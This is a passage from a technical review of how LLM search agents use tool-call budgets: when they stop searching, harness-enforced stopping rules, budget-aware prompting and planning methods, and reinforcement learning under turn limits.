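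Letting a model reason at length before each action did not solve the problem either. With this reasoning, Qwen3-32B answered on 97% of questions when the tool was permanently broken, up from 11% without it. But when the tool recovered after two failures, the model answered before getting any real result on 47% of questions. Its average score still rose, which again shows that the score is a poor indicator of why an agent stopped.

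Agents could switch to a backup search tool, which the prompt described as slower and more expensive. Both Qwen3 models usually switched after one useless result. Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17% of questions by its fourth action. Its success rate was 5% when the main tool was broken, even though the backup tool worked perfectly.

### Letting the harness stop the search

Since neither the prompt nor the running count made the small models act on their judgments, the researchers had the harness act on them instead. After each result, the harness asks a copy of the agent for its one-word judgment. After five "useless" judgments in a row, it withdraws the search tools and tells the agent to answer.

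A positive Δ is guaranteed under this rule, so it proves nothing by itself. The scores are more informative:

| Agent | Unaided | Budget stated | Rule enforced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 32.8% | 23.7% | 37.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 31.2% | 32.8% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 46.4% | 47.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 58.1% | 57.2% | 57.8% |
| Search-R1 | 40.3% | not run | 42.7% | not run |
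| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.1% | not run | 59.8% | not run |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.2% | not run | 65.3% | not run |

Every agent did better with the rule than without it, though Sonnet 5's gain could be due to chance. Stating the budget worked about as well as the rule for three of the four models tested with both, and much better for Qwen2.5-7B. The rule's advantage is that its stopping point doesn't move with the budget. When the budget doubled, Llama-3.1-8B and both Qwen3 models still typically answered at the sixth action under the rule, while the small models searched twice as long under the budget prompt.

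The researchers also ran the rule with random "useless" signals that occurred about as often as each model's own. The models' real judgments did better by only one to three percentage points. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the random signals produced more than half of the improvement, so much of the benefit came from making the agent answer at all. A crude check for whether a result shared enough words with the question worked about as well as the model's own judgment.

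The rule needs three to five extra judgment calls per question. If each used as much compute as a search, the rule would be less efficient than stating the budget. A version that uses less compute looks for phrases in the agent's ordinary reasoning that dismiss the last result. It performed within about one point of the original for Llama-3.1-8B and the Qwen3 models, but failed for Qwen2.5-7B, which rarely writes an assessment of a result.

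A fixed threshold does more harm when the source recovers late. In the main tests, a tool that failed at the start either recovered within three results or never did, so five failures in a row were a very safe sign that it would not recover. In tests where the tool recovered after five failures, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success from 41.0% to 19.7% and Qwen3-32B's from 42.7% to 29.0%. The harness removed the search tool just before the next search would have worked. A higher threshold would avoid this but waste more calls on dead sources. The right threshold depends on how often the source recovers, which the operator may not know.

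*When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (Soudani, Lingg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that tracks how many retrieved documents are new, how much the queries vary and how many parts of the question the evidence covers. The controller can let the agent continue, write a substantially different query for it, or make it stop and answer. On BrowseComp-Plus, it cut the average number of searches by an agent called Tongyi-DR from 77.8 to 33.6, and accuracy rose from 37.9% to 47.9%. It made another agent, which had been stopping too soon, search more.

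The controller did not always stop at the right time. On BrowseComp-Plus questions where it ended the search, agents found more of the relevant documents than they had without it 35% of the time and fewer 18%. The controller ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote the new queries, so some of the gain for weaker agents may come from having a stronger model help them search.

A harness can also prevent an agent from finishing. In *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026), a task counts as complete only if every claim in the answer traces back to recorded evidence and a program can recompute the result. On synthetic tasks with planted faults, this rule accepted none of 288 unsupported completions, while an existing checker accepted 252. An agent whose search tool has failed could never satisfy such a rule, so the harness would also need to give it another way to stop.

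### How far the result carries

A collection of ten paragraphs is tiny, and a paragraph about an unrelated subject is an unusually obvious search failure. Harder versions of the test used on-topic paragraphs that did not contain the answer. The open models still called these useless 76% to 97% of the time. After five such judgments, they gave an answer on 2% to 23% of questions. The gap between how often they judged paragraphs useless and how often they then answered was therefore narrower for some models, but it remained.

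*Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tests search agents at a realistic scale. The researchers took an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages and removed everything that answered the question. With a limit of eight searches, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 6.4 searches per HotpotQA question. When the tool reported that it had found no reliable results, Haiku admitted that it didn't know the answer on 80% of questions, up from 41%, but it still averaged 6.4 searches.

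Endless searching may not be a fixed trait of a model, since Qwen3-8B behaved differently in two studies. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, it made 7.9 calls on average with the permanently broken tool and almost never answered. In the test by Chandradevan and colleagues, it made 1.4 searches when the answer was missing and then gave a wrong answer on 84% of questions. That test had more plausible search results and different tools and instructions, any of which could account for the change. An operator who fixed either the endless searching or the wrong answers might well run into the other problem.

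Most of the models in the original experiment are also small by current standards. Claude Sonnet 5 is a partial exception to the experiment's main finding. It answered on 69 of 100 questions when the tool never worked, and at a given step it was more likely to answer after a longer run of failures. This difference was +0.12, measured with a version of Δ that uses the actual failures because the researchers had not saved most of the model's judgments. Sonnet 5 still used up its budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule would have triggered. The newer Claude models that Chandradevan and colleagues tested stopped earlier, with Sonnet 5.5 averaging 4.1 searches and Opus 5.5 averaging 3.3. Nobody has measured whether these models were responding to the evidence or just tend to search less.

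Stopping raised scores in these experiments largely because the models already knew some of the answers. HotpotQA draws on Wikipedia, and an agent got no credit for saying "I don't know". On FEVER, a set of claims to mark as true or false, a random guess is right half the time, and the enforced rule added 13 to 20 points. A model would have no memory of a company's private records, so stopping could save money without adding any correct answers, and it could also produce confident mistakes. When Chandradevan and colleagues removed the evidence, Opus 5.5 answered 41% of the HotpotQA questions correctly from memory and got about half wrong.

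The experiment also doesn't show how often real searches fail in this way. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) followed six larger agents on BrowseComp-Plus with a search tool that worked normally. The agents found most of their evidence early, and unsuccessful runs continued long afterwards. Limiting each run to 20 searches would have kept 86% to 92% of the correct answers, if the agents gave the same answers when cut short. This looks like the same persistence under natural conditions. But the researchers did not ask the agents to assess their results, so the extra searching could reflect poor judgment as easily as a failure to act on good judgment.

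The best evidence from larger models comes from programming. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave eight models software repairs that they could not complete without outside help, for example because the source files were read-only. After an average of 7.5 steps, the agents had enough evidence to conclude that they needed help, but they then made another 38.9 tool calls. In 34.0% of runs they continued to the 80-step limit, though GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra never did.

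Giving agents a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it, cut the share of runs that reached the limit to 6.7%. This worked much better than permission to answer from memory did for the small search models, perhaps because it gave the agent an acceptable way to finish without solving the task. It also led agents to stop too early in ten runs, nine of them by Terra, where the problem would have cleared after two failed calls.

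## Telling an agent how many tool calls it has left

In the broken-tool experiment, stating a budget raised the small models' scores mostly by making them answer just before the deadline, and when the deadline was later, they answered later. Agents with a working search tool often have the opposite problem and stop with most of their budget unused. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to correct this by showing the agent a running count of the calls it had left.

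### Budget and cost

Liu and colleagues treat the budget as a hard limit and ask for the best accuracy within it. In their notation, the aim is to

maximise over *π* the average E*ₓ*[1{*ŷ*(*x*; *π*) = *y*(*x*)}], subject to *cᵢ*(*x*; *π*) ≤ *bᵢ* for every tool *i* and every question *x*.

Here *π* is the agent's whole way of working, including its prompts and harness. *ŷ*(*x*; *π*) is its answer to question *x*, and *y*(*x*) is the right answer. The expression in braces equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't, so its average over all questions is the agent's accuracy. *bᵢ* is the budget for tool *i*, and *cᵢ*(*x*; *π*) is the number of calls the agent makes to that tool. The limit applies to each question separately, so the agent can't use calls left over from an easy question on a hard one.

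Nothing in this objective rewards an agent for leaving calls unspent. Liu and colleagues therefore measure spending separately, with a unified cost in dollars:

*C*(*x*; *π*) = *c*_token(*x*; *π*) + Σ*ᵢ* *cᵢ*(*x*; *π*) × *Pᵢ*.

The first term is what the model provider charges for input, cached and output tokens. *Pᵢ* is the price of one call to tool *i*, which they set at 0.1 cents for both searching and reading a page. At that price, tokens make up most of the cost. With its largest budget, their plain agent averaged 15.6 calls per question, and those calls cost 1.6 cents out of a total of 9.9. At the $5 per thousand searches that Xie and colleagues assumed, its searches alone would have cost about 7 cents.

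### What Budget Tracker adds to the prompt

The agent has two tools, one for searching and one for reading pages, each with its own budget. After every tool result, Budget Tracker inserts a block listing the calls used and remaining for each tool. With ten calls per tool, an agent that has made four searches and read one page sees "Query Budget Used: 4, Query Budget Remaining: 6", followed by the corresponding counts for pages.

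The tracker also puts advice at the start of the prompt, which changes with the share of the budget that remains:

| Budget remaining | Searches at a time | Pages at a time | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 3 to 5 varied queries | up to 2 or 3 | explore broadly |
| 30% to 70% | 2 or 3 refined queries | 1 or 2 | fill the main gaps |
| 10% to 30% | 1 focused query | at most 1 | check one critical fact, or answer |
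| Under 10% | 1, only if essential | 1, only if essential | answer, or write "None" if still unsure |

Each query counts against the budget separately, even if the agent sends several together. Under this advice, the first batch can use up half of a ten-query budget.

Liu and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp in a ReAct-style loop, with and without the tracker:

| Agent | Budget per tool | Correct | Searches | Pages read | Cost per question |
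|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2¢ |
| Plain | 30 | 10.5% | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0¢ |
| Plain | 100 | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9¢ |
| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8¢ |

The plain agent usually stopped on its own, so giving it ten times the budget less than doubled its searches. Fewer than 1% of its runs needed more than 50 searches. With the tracker and a budget of ten, the agent matched the plain agent's best score at 31% lower cost. It cost 31% more than the plain agent on the same budget, and its accuracy was 2.5 points higher.

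These differences are close to the size of the noise. The plain agent gained 2.1 points when its budget rose from 30 searches to 100, although only 9% of its runs had reached the limit of 30. For the larger budget to explain the whole gain, nearly a quarter of the runs that reached the limit would have had to turn from wrong to right. That is about twice the agent's usual success rate, and those questions were probably harder than average. Some of the gain is likely to be chance, and some of the tracker's gain may be too.

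A broader comparison, with 100 calls allowed per tool, provides better evidence that the tracker helps at all. Liu and colleagues tested three models on BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH (a Chinese counterpart with 289 questions) and HLE-Search (200 expert-level questions that require searching). The tracker improved all nine scores by 1.0 to 2.6 points, so the effect is probably real but small.

It's also unclear what produces the effect. The tracker combines a count with advice about strategy, and Liu and colleagues did not test the count alone. They point out that agents with the tracker spend a larger share of their calls on reading full pages, but reading full pages is also part of the advice.

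### BATS

Liu and colleagues built a larger system around the tracker, called BATS (Budget-Aware Test-time Scaling). It works in these steps:

1. The model sorts the question's clues into two kinds. Exploration clues are broad enough to produce candidates, and verification clues are narrow details for checking a candidate. In the Plastic Man question, a character with a television show between the 1960s and 1980s could serve for exploration, and the limit of 50 episodes for verification. A search that starts from a verification clue may find the answer at once, but more often it wastes calls.
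2. The model writes a plan as a branching checklist. It marks each step as pending, done, failed or partly done, records what the step cost, and adds branches for alternative leads. It never deletes a step, so that it doesn't repeat one that failed.
3. When the model proposes an answer, a separate prompt checks it against every clue and labels each one satisfied, contradicted or unverifiable.
4. If every clue is satisfied, BATS stores the answer. If a few clues remain unverifiable, the approach looks sound and enough budget is left, the model continues. Otherwise it pivots, which means that it writes a summary of what went wrong and starts again with a new plan.
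5. BATS repeats this until either tool's budget runs out, even after it has stored an answer. A model then picks the best of the stored answers, or BATS returns the last proposal if it stored none.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a limit of 100 calls per tool, BATS got 24.6% of the BrowseComp questions right, against 12.6% for the plain agent. The scores were 46.0% and 31.5% on BrowseComp-ZH, and 27.0% and 20.5% on HLE-Search. Although both agents had the same limit, BATS cost about eleven times as much as the plain agent on BrowseComp. It averaged 87.3 searches, 13.6 pages and about $1.10 per question.

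Running the plain agent repeatedly and taking a majority vote makes a fairer comparison, because it can spend as much as BATS. On 200 BrowseComp questions, BATS beat this method at every budget tested. On BrowseComp-ZH, a version of BATS that stopped at its first verified answer passed 37% at about 23 cents per question, while majority voting needed more than 50 cents to reach that score. So BATS does seem to use its calls better, though by less than the headline scores suggest.

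The checking step contributed more to the BrowseComp gain than the planning step did. The version that stops at the first verified answer scored 18.7%. Its score fell to 17.0% without planning, 15.4% without checking, and 14.6% with only the tracker left. Continuing after a verified answer added another 5.9 points to the full version's score.

BATS is a poor fit for questions that have no answer, because its checking prompt assumes an answer exists and its final judge may not choose "None".

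### Spreading a budget over several branches

BATS mostly follows one line of search until the model proposes an answer, so it can use many calls on a dead end. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces Budget-Aware Value Tree (BAVT), which keeps several partial searches open in a tree and chooses which one to extend after every step.

After each tool call, the same model acts as a critic and estimates how much the new result added. The program adds this estimate to the value of the previous step. If the total passes a threshold, the model answers. If the last step added nothing, the model tries a different direction, and otherwise it continues along the same branch.

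The program then chooses the next branch at random, with a probability that depends on the remaining budget. Let *r* be the fraction left of the tool calls or of the output tokens, whichever is smaller. The probability of choosing branch *i*, with value *Vᵢ*, is

*Vᵢ*^(1/*r*) / Σ*ⱼ* *Vⱼ*^(1/*r*).

For example, suppose two branches have invented values of 0.6 and 0.3. With the full budget left, *r* is 1 and the program picks the better branch two times in three. With a quarter left, the exponent is 4, so the odds rise from 2:1 to 16:1 and the program picks it 94% of the time. The search starts broad and narrows as the budget runs down, without the model having to decide this.

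Li and colleagues compared BAVT with majority voting over independent runs on HotpotQA and three similar sets of questions. With GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, BAVT answered 33.8% of questions exactly right with a limit of five tool calls. Voting answered 19.4% right with five calls and 33.4% with 20. With Qwen3-30B, voting hardly improved between five and 20 calls (28.9% to 29.3%), while BAVT reached 38.6% with five.

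In the tests at ten calls, voting scored 26.8%, and a tree with random choices scored 21.5% because it scattered the calls over poor branches. Adding the critic's values raised the tree's score to 30.9%, and adding the budget exponent raised it to 38.8%, so about two-thirds of the gain over voting came with the exponent. But the budget counts only tool calls and output tokens, not the text the model reads, so the comparison leaves out all the critic's reading.

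Li and colleagues also prove that, with a large enough budget, BAVT has a high probability of reaching an answer, though not necessarily a correct one. The proof assumes that some branch makes measurable progress at every step.

### A controller outside the model

Budget Tracker lets the model decide how to use the count. In *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (Fang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a program built on top of BAVT makes that decision. Before each step, the program scores three actions: search, decompose and answer. Decomposing also uses a search, but aims it at a missing link between two facts. The program then has the model carry out the highest-scoring action.

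They call the score the value of information, meaning the expected benefit of an action per unit of budget:

score = max(0, progress + structure − penalty) / (cost + *ε*).

The progress term comes from the critic. The structure term covers features of the search so far, such as a missing link, repeated queries or weak support for an answer. The penalty makes searching and decomposing less attractive as the budget shrinks. It can be negative for answering, which raises that action's score. Cost is how much of the remaining budget the action is expected to use, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Fang and colleagues set the weights by hand and used the same ones throughout.

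Suppose the question is where a film's director was born. The agent has found the director's name and has one search and half of its output tokens left. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Action | Progress | Structure | Penalty | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Decompose | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Answer | 0.15 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

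The program tells the model to search for the director's birthplace. If the tokens had almost run out, the penalty on searching might be 0.55 and its cost 1.5, for a score of 0.10. With a penalty of −0.15, answering would score 0.40, so the program would tell the model to answer even though the agent hasn't found the birthplace. Fixed rules called guards can override the scores in such cases, for example by requiring a minimum number of searches on questions that combine several facts.

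Fang and colleagues tested this on four sets of questions with very small budgets, from one search and 100 output tokens to three searches and 500. A run that went over either limit counted as wrong. The table gives the average share of exactly right answers over the four sets with Qwen3-32B:

| Searches, output tokens | Value of information | BAVT | BATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 100 | 13% | 10% | 2% |
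| 2, 200 | 35% | 26% | 5% |
| 2, 300 | 42% | 33% | 43% |
| 3, 500 | 49% | 41% | 47% |

The new controller beat BAVT at every budget, which is the fairest comparison because both use the same tree search. The controller's large average lead over BATS comes almost entirely from the two smallest budgets. BATS rose from 5% to 43% with 100 more output tokens and no more searches, so its low score at the lower limit was due to output length rather than its choice of searches. With the extra tokens, it performed about as well as the controller. With the larger Qwen3.5-122B, BATS and BAVT led in several of the tests at higher budgets.

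Fang and colleagues' tests of the separate parts don't clearly support their conclusion that the budget penalty matters most. With a budget of two searches and 300 tokens, the full controller averaged 44% and BAVT 33%. Removing any one part (the penalty, the division by cost, the structural features or the guards) lowered the controller's score to between 32% and 35%. The differences among these reduced versions mean little, because the full controller's score on one set of questions differed by three points between two reports of the same setting.

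These budgets are also much smaller than those of current search agents. A rule for allocating three searches may not help an agent that makes 87. The program also still relies on a model's estimate of progress.

### Where the curve flattens

Plotting accuracy against the tool-call budget shows how many calls are worth allowing. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (Dragic, Rio and Ifrah, 2026) does this for a DeepSeek V4-Flash agent that searches a knowledge graph, a network of linked entries. The graph describes a fictional bicycle factory, with entries for its rules, its concepts and the database tables that hold its records. A program checks the agent's answers against results computed from the database. The agent is told its budget at the start and warned when it has used about 80% of it.

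On the larger set of 258 questions, accuracy was 63.6% with ten calls, rose steeply up to 30 calls, and then stayed flat up to 50. Accuracy followed the same pattern on a smaller set of 148 questions.

The rise comes mostly from fewer runs being truncated. A run is truncated if it uses up its budget before the agent chooses to answer, and the agent must then answer with whatever it has found. On the larger set, 118 runs were truncated with a limit of ten calls and 11 with a limit of 30. With a limit of 30 or more, the agent averaged about 13 turns, so ten calls were too few for many questions. Raising the limit above 30 could help only those 11 runs, unless the larger stated budget also changed how the agent searched.

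A truncated run can still produce a correct answer. With a limit of ten calls, the agent got 164 questions right but finished only 140 runs on its own, so at least 24 of its forced answers were correct. The experiment can't show whether announcing the budget helped, because Dragic and colleagues announced it in every run. It does show that announcing the budget won't prevent truncation if the task needs more calls than the limit allows.

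Gemini 2.5 Pro's curve on BrowseComp also flattened. But while the factory agent had mostly finished its work by 30 calls, Gemini stopped after about 14 searches with seven out of eight questions wrong, so it could have gained a lot by using its budget better. Current models may need less prompting to continue. In OpenRouter's runs, Claude Opus 5 still gained more than 20 points between five and 25 turns.

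Anthropic limits some of its tests by tokens, which makes them hard to compare with tests that limit tool calls. At a limit of 10 million tokens, All Things How lists BrowseComp scores of 83.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 79.3% for the newer Opus 4.7. In the same list, Opus 4.7 was also much worse at finding details in long texts (59.2% against 91.9% at 256,000 tokens), which may partly explain its lower BrowseComp score. Stated limits can also be wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 originally gave the limit for one test as a million tokens, which was corrected six days later to "an unlimited token budget".

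### Better timing or better searching

Telling an agent its budget can raise its score, either by helping it finish before the harness cuts it off or by helping it choose its calls better. The small models that waited for the deadline when their tool was broken gained only by finishing before the cutoff.

Budget Tracker's largest gain looks like a matter of timing too. Liu and colleagues also tested it with Gemini 3 Flash on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs. With a limit of 50 calls, the tracker raised the share of completed repairs from 36.8% to 55.4%. But the agent without the tracker averaged 46 calls, so the limit must have interrupted many of its runs. Allowing it ten more calls raised its share to 53.2%, nearly as much as adding the tracker did.

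On BrowseComp with 100 calls per tool, the tracker added two points even though none of the plain Gemini 2.5 Pro agent's runs reached the limit, so timing can't explain the gain. Either the agent searched for longer or it searched better. This is the strongest evidence that a budget notice can do more than prevent a cutoff, although the advice in the prompt may have caused the gain instead.

Gemini also doesn't seem to use its whole budget on every task. In simulated customer-service conversations, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the tracker averaged 5.4 calls with a limit of ten and 6.8 with a limit of 50. Its success rate rose from 55.5% to 63.2%, and it beat the plain agent at both limits. These averages don't show whether the agent stopped because of what it had found. Testing that would require comparing runs of equal length with different evidence, as the broken-tool experiment did.

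An operator with many questions may want to limit the total number of calls and let a model decide which questions to use them on. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared what seven models gained from their calls with the most they could have gained by using the same number on the right questions. The models gained much less than that and often exceeded their limit. Liu and colleagues also observed that models tend to underestimate how much they use, which is one reason to have the harness count the calls and enforce the limit.

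Wu and colleagues then trained a small classifier on each open model's internal activity to predict which questions it would fail without a tool. Giving the calls to the highest-ranked questions usually improved scores. With enough searches for 40% of the questions in a task about describing people and things, one version of Qwen3-30B improved from 0.74 to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Llama 3.2 3B improved from 0.64 to 0.67. The baseline was easy to beat because it gave the calls to the first questions on which the model asked for a search, regardless of difficulty.

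Predicting whether a search would help was harder, and a classifier trained to do so brought only small, inconsistent gains. Whether a search helps depends on what the search engine will return as well as on what the model knows. Any controller that ranks actions by expected value has to make the same prediction.

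## Training a search agent under a turn limit

A turn limit can also apply during training, where it affects which search habits the model learns. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Multi-Turn Search Agents*, Kalyan and Andrews (2025) limited a 14-billion-parameter model's turns during training and, in a separate experiment, limited the turns of an already trained model.

### Learning from final answers

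In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each training question many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. This requires no examples of good searches. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to small Qwen2.5 models, and later studies often use its approach as a starting point or a baseline. An attempt scored 1 if its final answer matched the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% over seven sets of questions, compared with 30.4% for an untrained model that retrieved passages once and answered.

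Jin and colleagues allowed four actions per attempt. Their published algorithm counts the answer as an action, so the model could search at most three times and still answer. If it used its fourth action to search, the attempt ended without an answer and received no reward. Yet they told the model in the prompt that it could search as often as it wanted.

Many of the later studies use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares attempts at the same question with one another. In a simple form, if attempt *i* earns a reward *Rᵢ* and there are *G* attempts, its advantage is

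*Aᵢ* = *Rᵢ* − (*R*₁ + … + *R_G*) / *G*.

Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

### When careful searching earns nothing

Suppose a question needs six searches, the limit is four, and the model attempts the question ten times. In six attempts it searches carefully, reaches the limit and gets no reward. In the other four it guesses after one or two searches, and one guess is right. The average reward is 0.1, so each careful attempt has an advantage of −0.1. The correct guess has an advantage of +0.9 and the three wrong ones −0.1 each, so the four guesses average +0.15. Training therefore favours guessing, although only careful searching could answer the question reliably.

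The table adds two variations with invented success rates. In the second row, the harness forces an answer at the limit, and two of the six careful attempts succeed on partial evidence. In the third row, the limit is eight searches, and three of the careful attempts succeed.

| Condition | Careful attempts correct | Their average advantage | Guesses correct | Their average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
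| Limit of 4, unfinished attempts earn 0 | 0 of 6 | −0.10 | 1 of 4 | +0.15 |
| Limit of 4, answer forced | 2 of 6 | +0.03 | 1 of 4 | −0.05 |
| Limit of 8 | 3 of 6 | +0.10 | 1 of 4 | −0.15 |

If none of the guesses had been right under the first condition, all ten attempts would have earned zero. Every advantage would then also be zero, so the model would learn nothing from the question.

### The legal-search study

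Kalyan and Andrews built a set of 2,300 questions from five years of Singapore court judgments. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote ten candidate questions per judgment, based on patterns in queries from practising lawyers, and the researchers filtered them for realism, difficulty and variety. The agent could search by keyword, search by meaning, or read a section of a judgment, with one tool call per turn. The baseline ran both kinds of search once on the original question, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered from the results.

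| Agent | Average turns | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, trained | 6.2 | 85% |
| OpenAI o3 | 7.1 | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.4 | 66% |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 3.7 | 53% |
| Single retrieval (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 1.0 | 33% |

Unlike the larger models, the trained model had practised on these judgments with these tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the trained model's answers during training, so the model may have partly learned what Gemini accepts. The result shows how much a small model can gain from specialising, but not that it is a better searcher in general.

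The reward was more detailed than Search-R1's. A correct answer with proper citations scored between 1 and 2 points, and scored higher if the agent used fewer turns. "I don't know" scored between 0 and 1, and a wrong answer between −1 and 0, with small credits for finding the right documents. Formatting errors, such as a malformed tool call, scored between −2 and −1.

This makes guessing much less attractive. Taking the middle of each range, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores 1.5*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 0.5 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0.5, so guessing is better only if *p* is above one half. Under Search-R1's reward, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than no answer.

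To test the effect of a limit on finished models, Kalyan and Andrews forced an answer after a fixed number of turns, from one to ten. All three models did better with more turns, but untrained Qwen3-14B levelled off after six. It averaged 3.7 turns without a limit, so the higher limits probably interrupted few of its searches. The trained version and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept improving up to ten turns. The trained version trailed Gemini with fewer than five turns but beat it with more.

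The trained model had learned to search with plenty of turns, so its weakness under short limits could come from having to answer partway through a search. Alternatively, Gemini may be better at answering from little evidence. Testing a version of Qwen3-14B trained for short searches would help to separate these explanations.

Kalyan and Andrews trained a version with a limit of two turns, and it did not improve. Without the limit, the share of answers that included the correct document rose from about 40% to 85% over 300 training steps. With the limit, it stayed around its starting level of 10% to 15%.

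Before training, the model included the right document far less often when it had only two turns. With training, it gained about 45 points without the restriction and roughly zero with it, and the difference between these gains is the limit's effect on learning. The difference between the final scores combines both effects, because the researchers measured each model under its own training limit. They planned to test how well the two-turn model generalised but report no result for it with more turns, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model trained on short searches can use a longer limit later.

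They attribute the failure to a shortage of correct answers for GRPO to learn from. This is plausible but doesn't necessarily follow from the figures. The model made six attempts at each question. If each attempt had an independent 10% to 15% chance of including the right document, 47% to 62% of the questions would produce at least one success. In practice, the successes probably clustered on easy questions, which would leave more questions with none.

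The model should also have learned something from the reward even without correct answers, since "I don't know" earned more than a wrong answer. We can't tell from the tracked measure whether the two-turn model became more willing to say "I don't know".

### Raising the limit

Early training systems had reason to keep turn limits low, because they collected a whole batch of attempts before updating the model, and processors sat idle until the slowest attempt finished. Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Ten Turns* that the longest attempts could generate a hundred times as many tokens as the short ones.

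Their system, ASearcher, runs each attempt independently and updates the model as soon as enough have finished. Unfinished attempts continue under the updated model instead of losing their work. This let the researchers set limits of 32 turns for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and 128 turns for the larger QwQ-32B. The paper gives the length of QwQ's longest training attempts as more than 100 turns in one place and 70 tool calls in another, but both are far above the earlier limits of ten or fewer.

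Training raised the QwQ agent's score by 15.0 points to 58.7% on GAIA, a test for general assistants, and by 22.4 points to 51.1% on xBench-DeepSearch. A 32-billion-parameter Search-R1 scored 28.6% on GAIA and 19.5% on xBench-DeepSearch. Gao and colleagues attribute Search-R1's short searches to its training limit of about four turns. The comparison can't establish this, because ASearcher also started from a different model, had a web browser during training and learned from harder questions.

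They also forced the trained QwQ agent to use a minimum number of turns before answering, and its average accuracy rose as the minimum increased. This is clearer evidence that longer searches help at test time, since the model stayed the same. It doesn't show whether a model trained under a low limit would benefit as much.

An agent may search much less than its turn limit allows. With 32 turns available, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models searched more as training progressed, but reached only about six queries per question.

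### Questions that need long searches

If two searches are enough to answer a question, a third can't improve the reward, whatever the turn limit. Search-R1 was trained on HotpotQA, whose questions typically combine two passages, and Natural Questions, which usually require a single lookup. Training on these questions does little to teach a model what to do after five searches have turned up nothing useful. The questions may therefore be as good an explanation as the turn limit for why Search-R1 runs so few searches.

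Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), at Tencent, reached the same conclusion about one- and two-step questions. When they instead trained Qwen3-8B on ASearcher's synthetic questions, it reliably made ten or more retrieval turns without first being trained to imitate recorded searches. Starting with imitation could help with long searches, but it also tended to make the model search repeatedly on simple questions.

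Gao and colleagues got harder questions partly by discarding easy ones. They trained a preliminary model on 304,000 existing questions and had it answer each one 16 times. They dropped a question if the model never got it right, got it right at least half the time, or could find the answer with at most one search. This left about 16,000 questions.

The researchers also had an agent make simple questions harder. One question began as "When was Michael P. Hein born?" The agent replaced the name with facts about his career as a county executive in New York, including a decision about the Catskill Mountain Railroad. It then replaced the railroad's name with "a historic mountain railway". A searcher has to identify the railway and the official before looking up the birthday. Vaguer wording can leave a question with several valid answers, so the researchers had a model attempt each question and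 checked whether any answer that differed from the intended one was also valid.

QwQ's second stage of training used only questions that needed at least five tool calls. Its score rose by another 5.9 points on GAIA and 9.0 on xBench-DeepSearch, though some of this gain may come from the additional training rather than the choice of questions.

The search engine used in training can have a similar effect. In their work on DR Tulu 2, Chen and colleagues found that training an agent with a weaker search engine made it search more persistently and answer more accurately on the live web. A likely reason is that a weaker engine finds the right page on the first try less often, so the same question takes more searches.

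### Hundreds of calls and unfinished attempts

*MiroThinker* (2025), from the MiroMind Team, describes open models that can make up to 600 tool calls within a context window of 256,000 tokens. That averages about 430 tokens per call, too few to keep every result, so the harness keeps the model's reasoning and calls but only the five most recent tool results. A later version, described in *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), can also abandon an attempt and start again with only the original question.

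The first MiroThinker learned by imitating recorded searches, then by comparing successful and unsuccessful ones, and finally by reinforcement learning. On four benchmarks, the 30-billion-parameter model searched for much longer after reinforcement learning than after imitation alone, and its scores were 8 to 10 points higher on average. The MiroMind Team attributes the gain to deeper searching, but training could also have improved the queries or the model's use of evidence. The team also found that some of the extra tool calls were redundant.

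When enough attempts have finished to fill a training batch, MiroThinker's system returns the unfinished questions to a queue for the next round. This avoids scoring a search as a failure just because it was slow, but each batch favours searches that finish quickly. If returned questions have to start from the beginning, those that always take a long time could keep missing the batch.

The team also discards some finished attempts before training. For example, it drops correct attempts in which the search hit more than five network failures in a row. It also drops incorrect attempts if the model repeated the same action in a loop or stopped without exploring. This keeps low-quality examples out of the comparison, but it also removes some of the evidence that stopping too soon leads to wrong answers.

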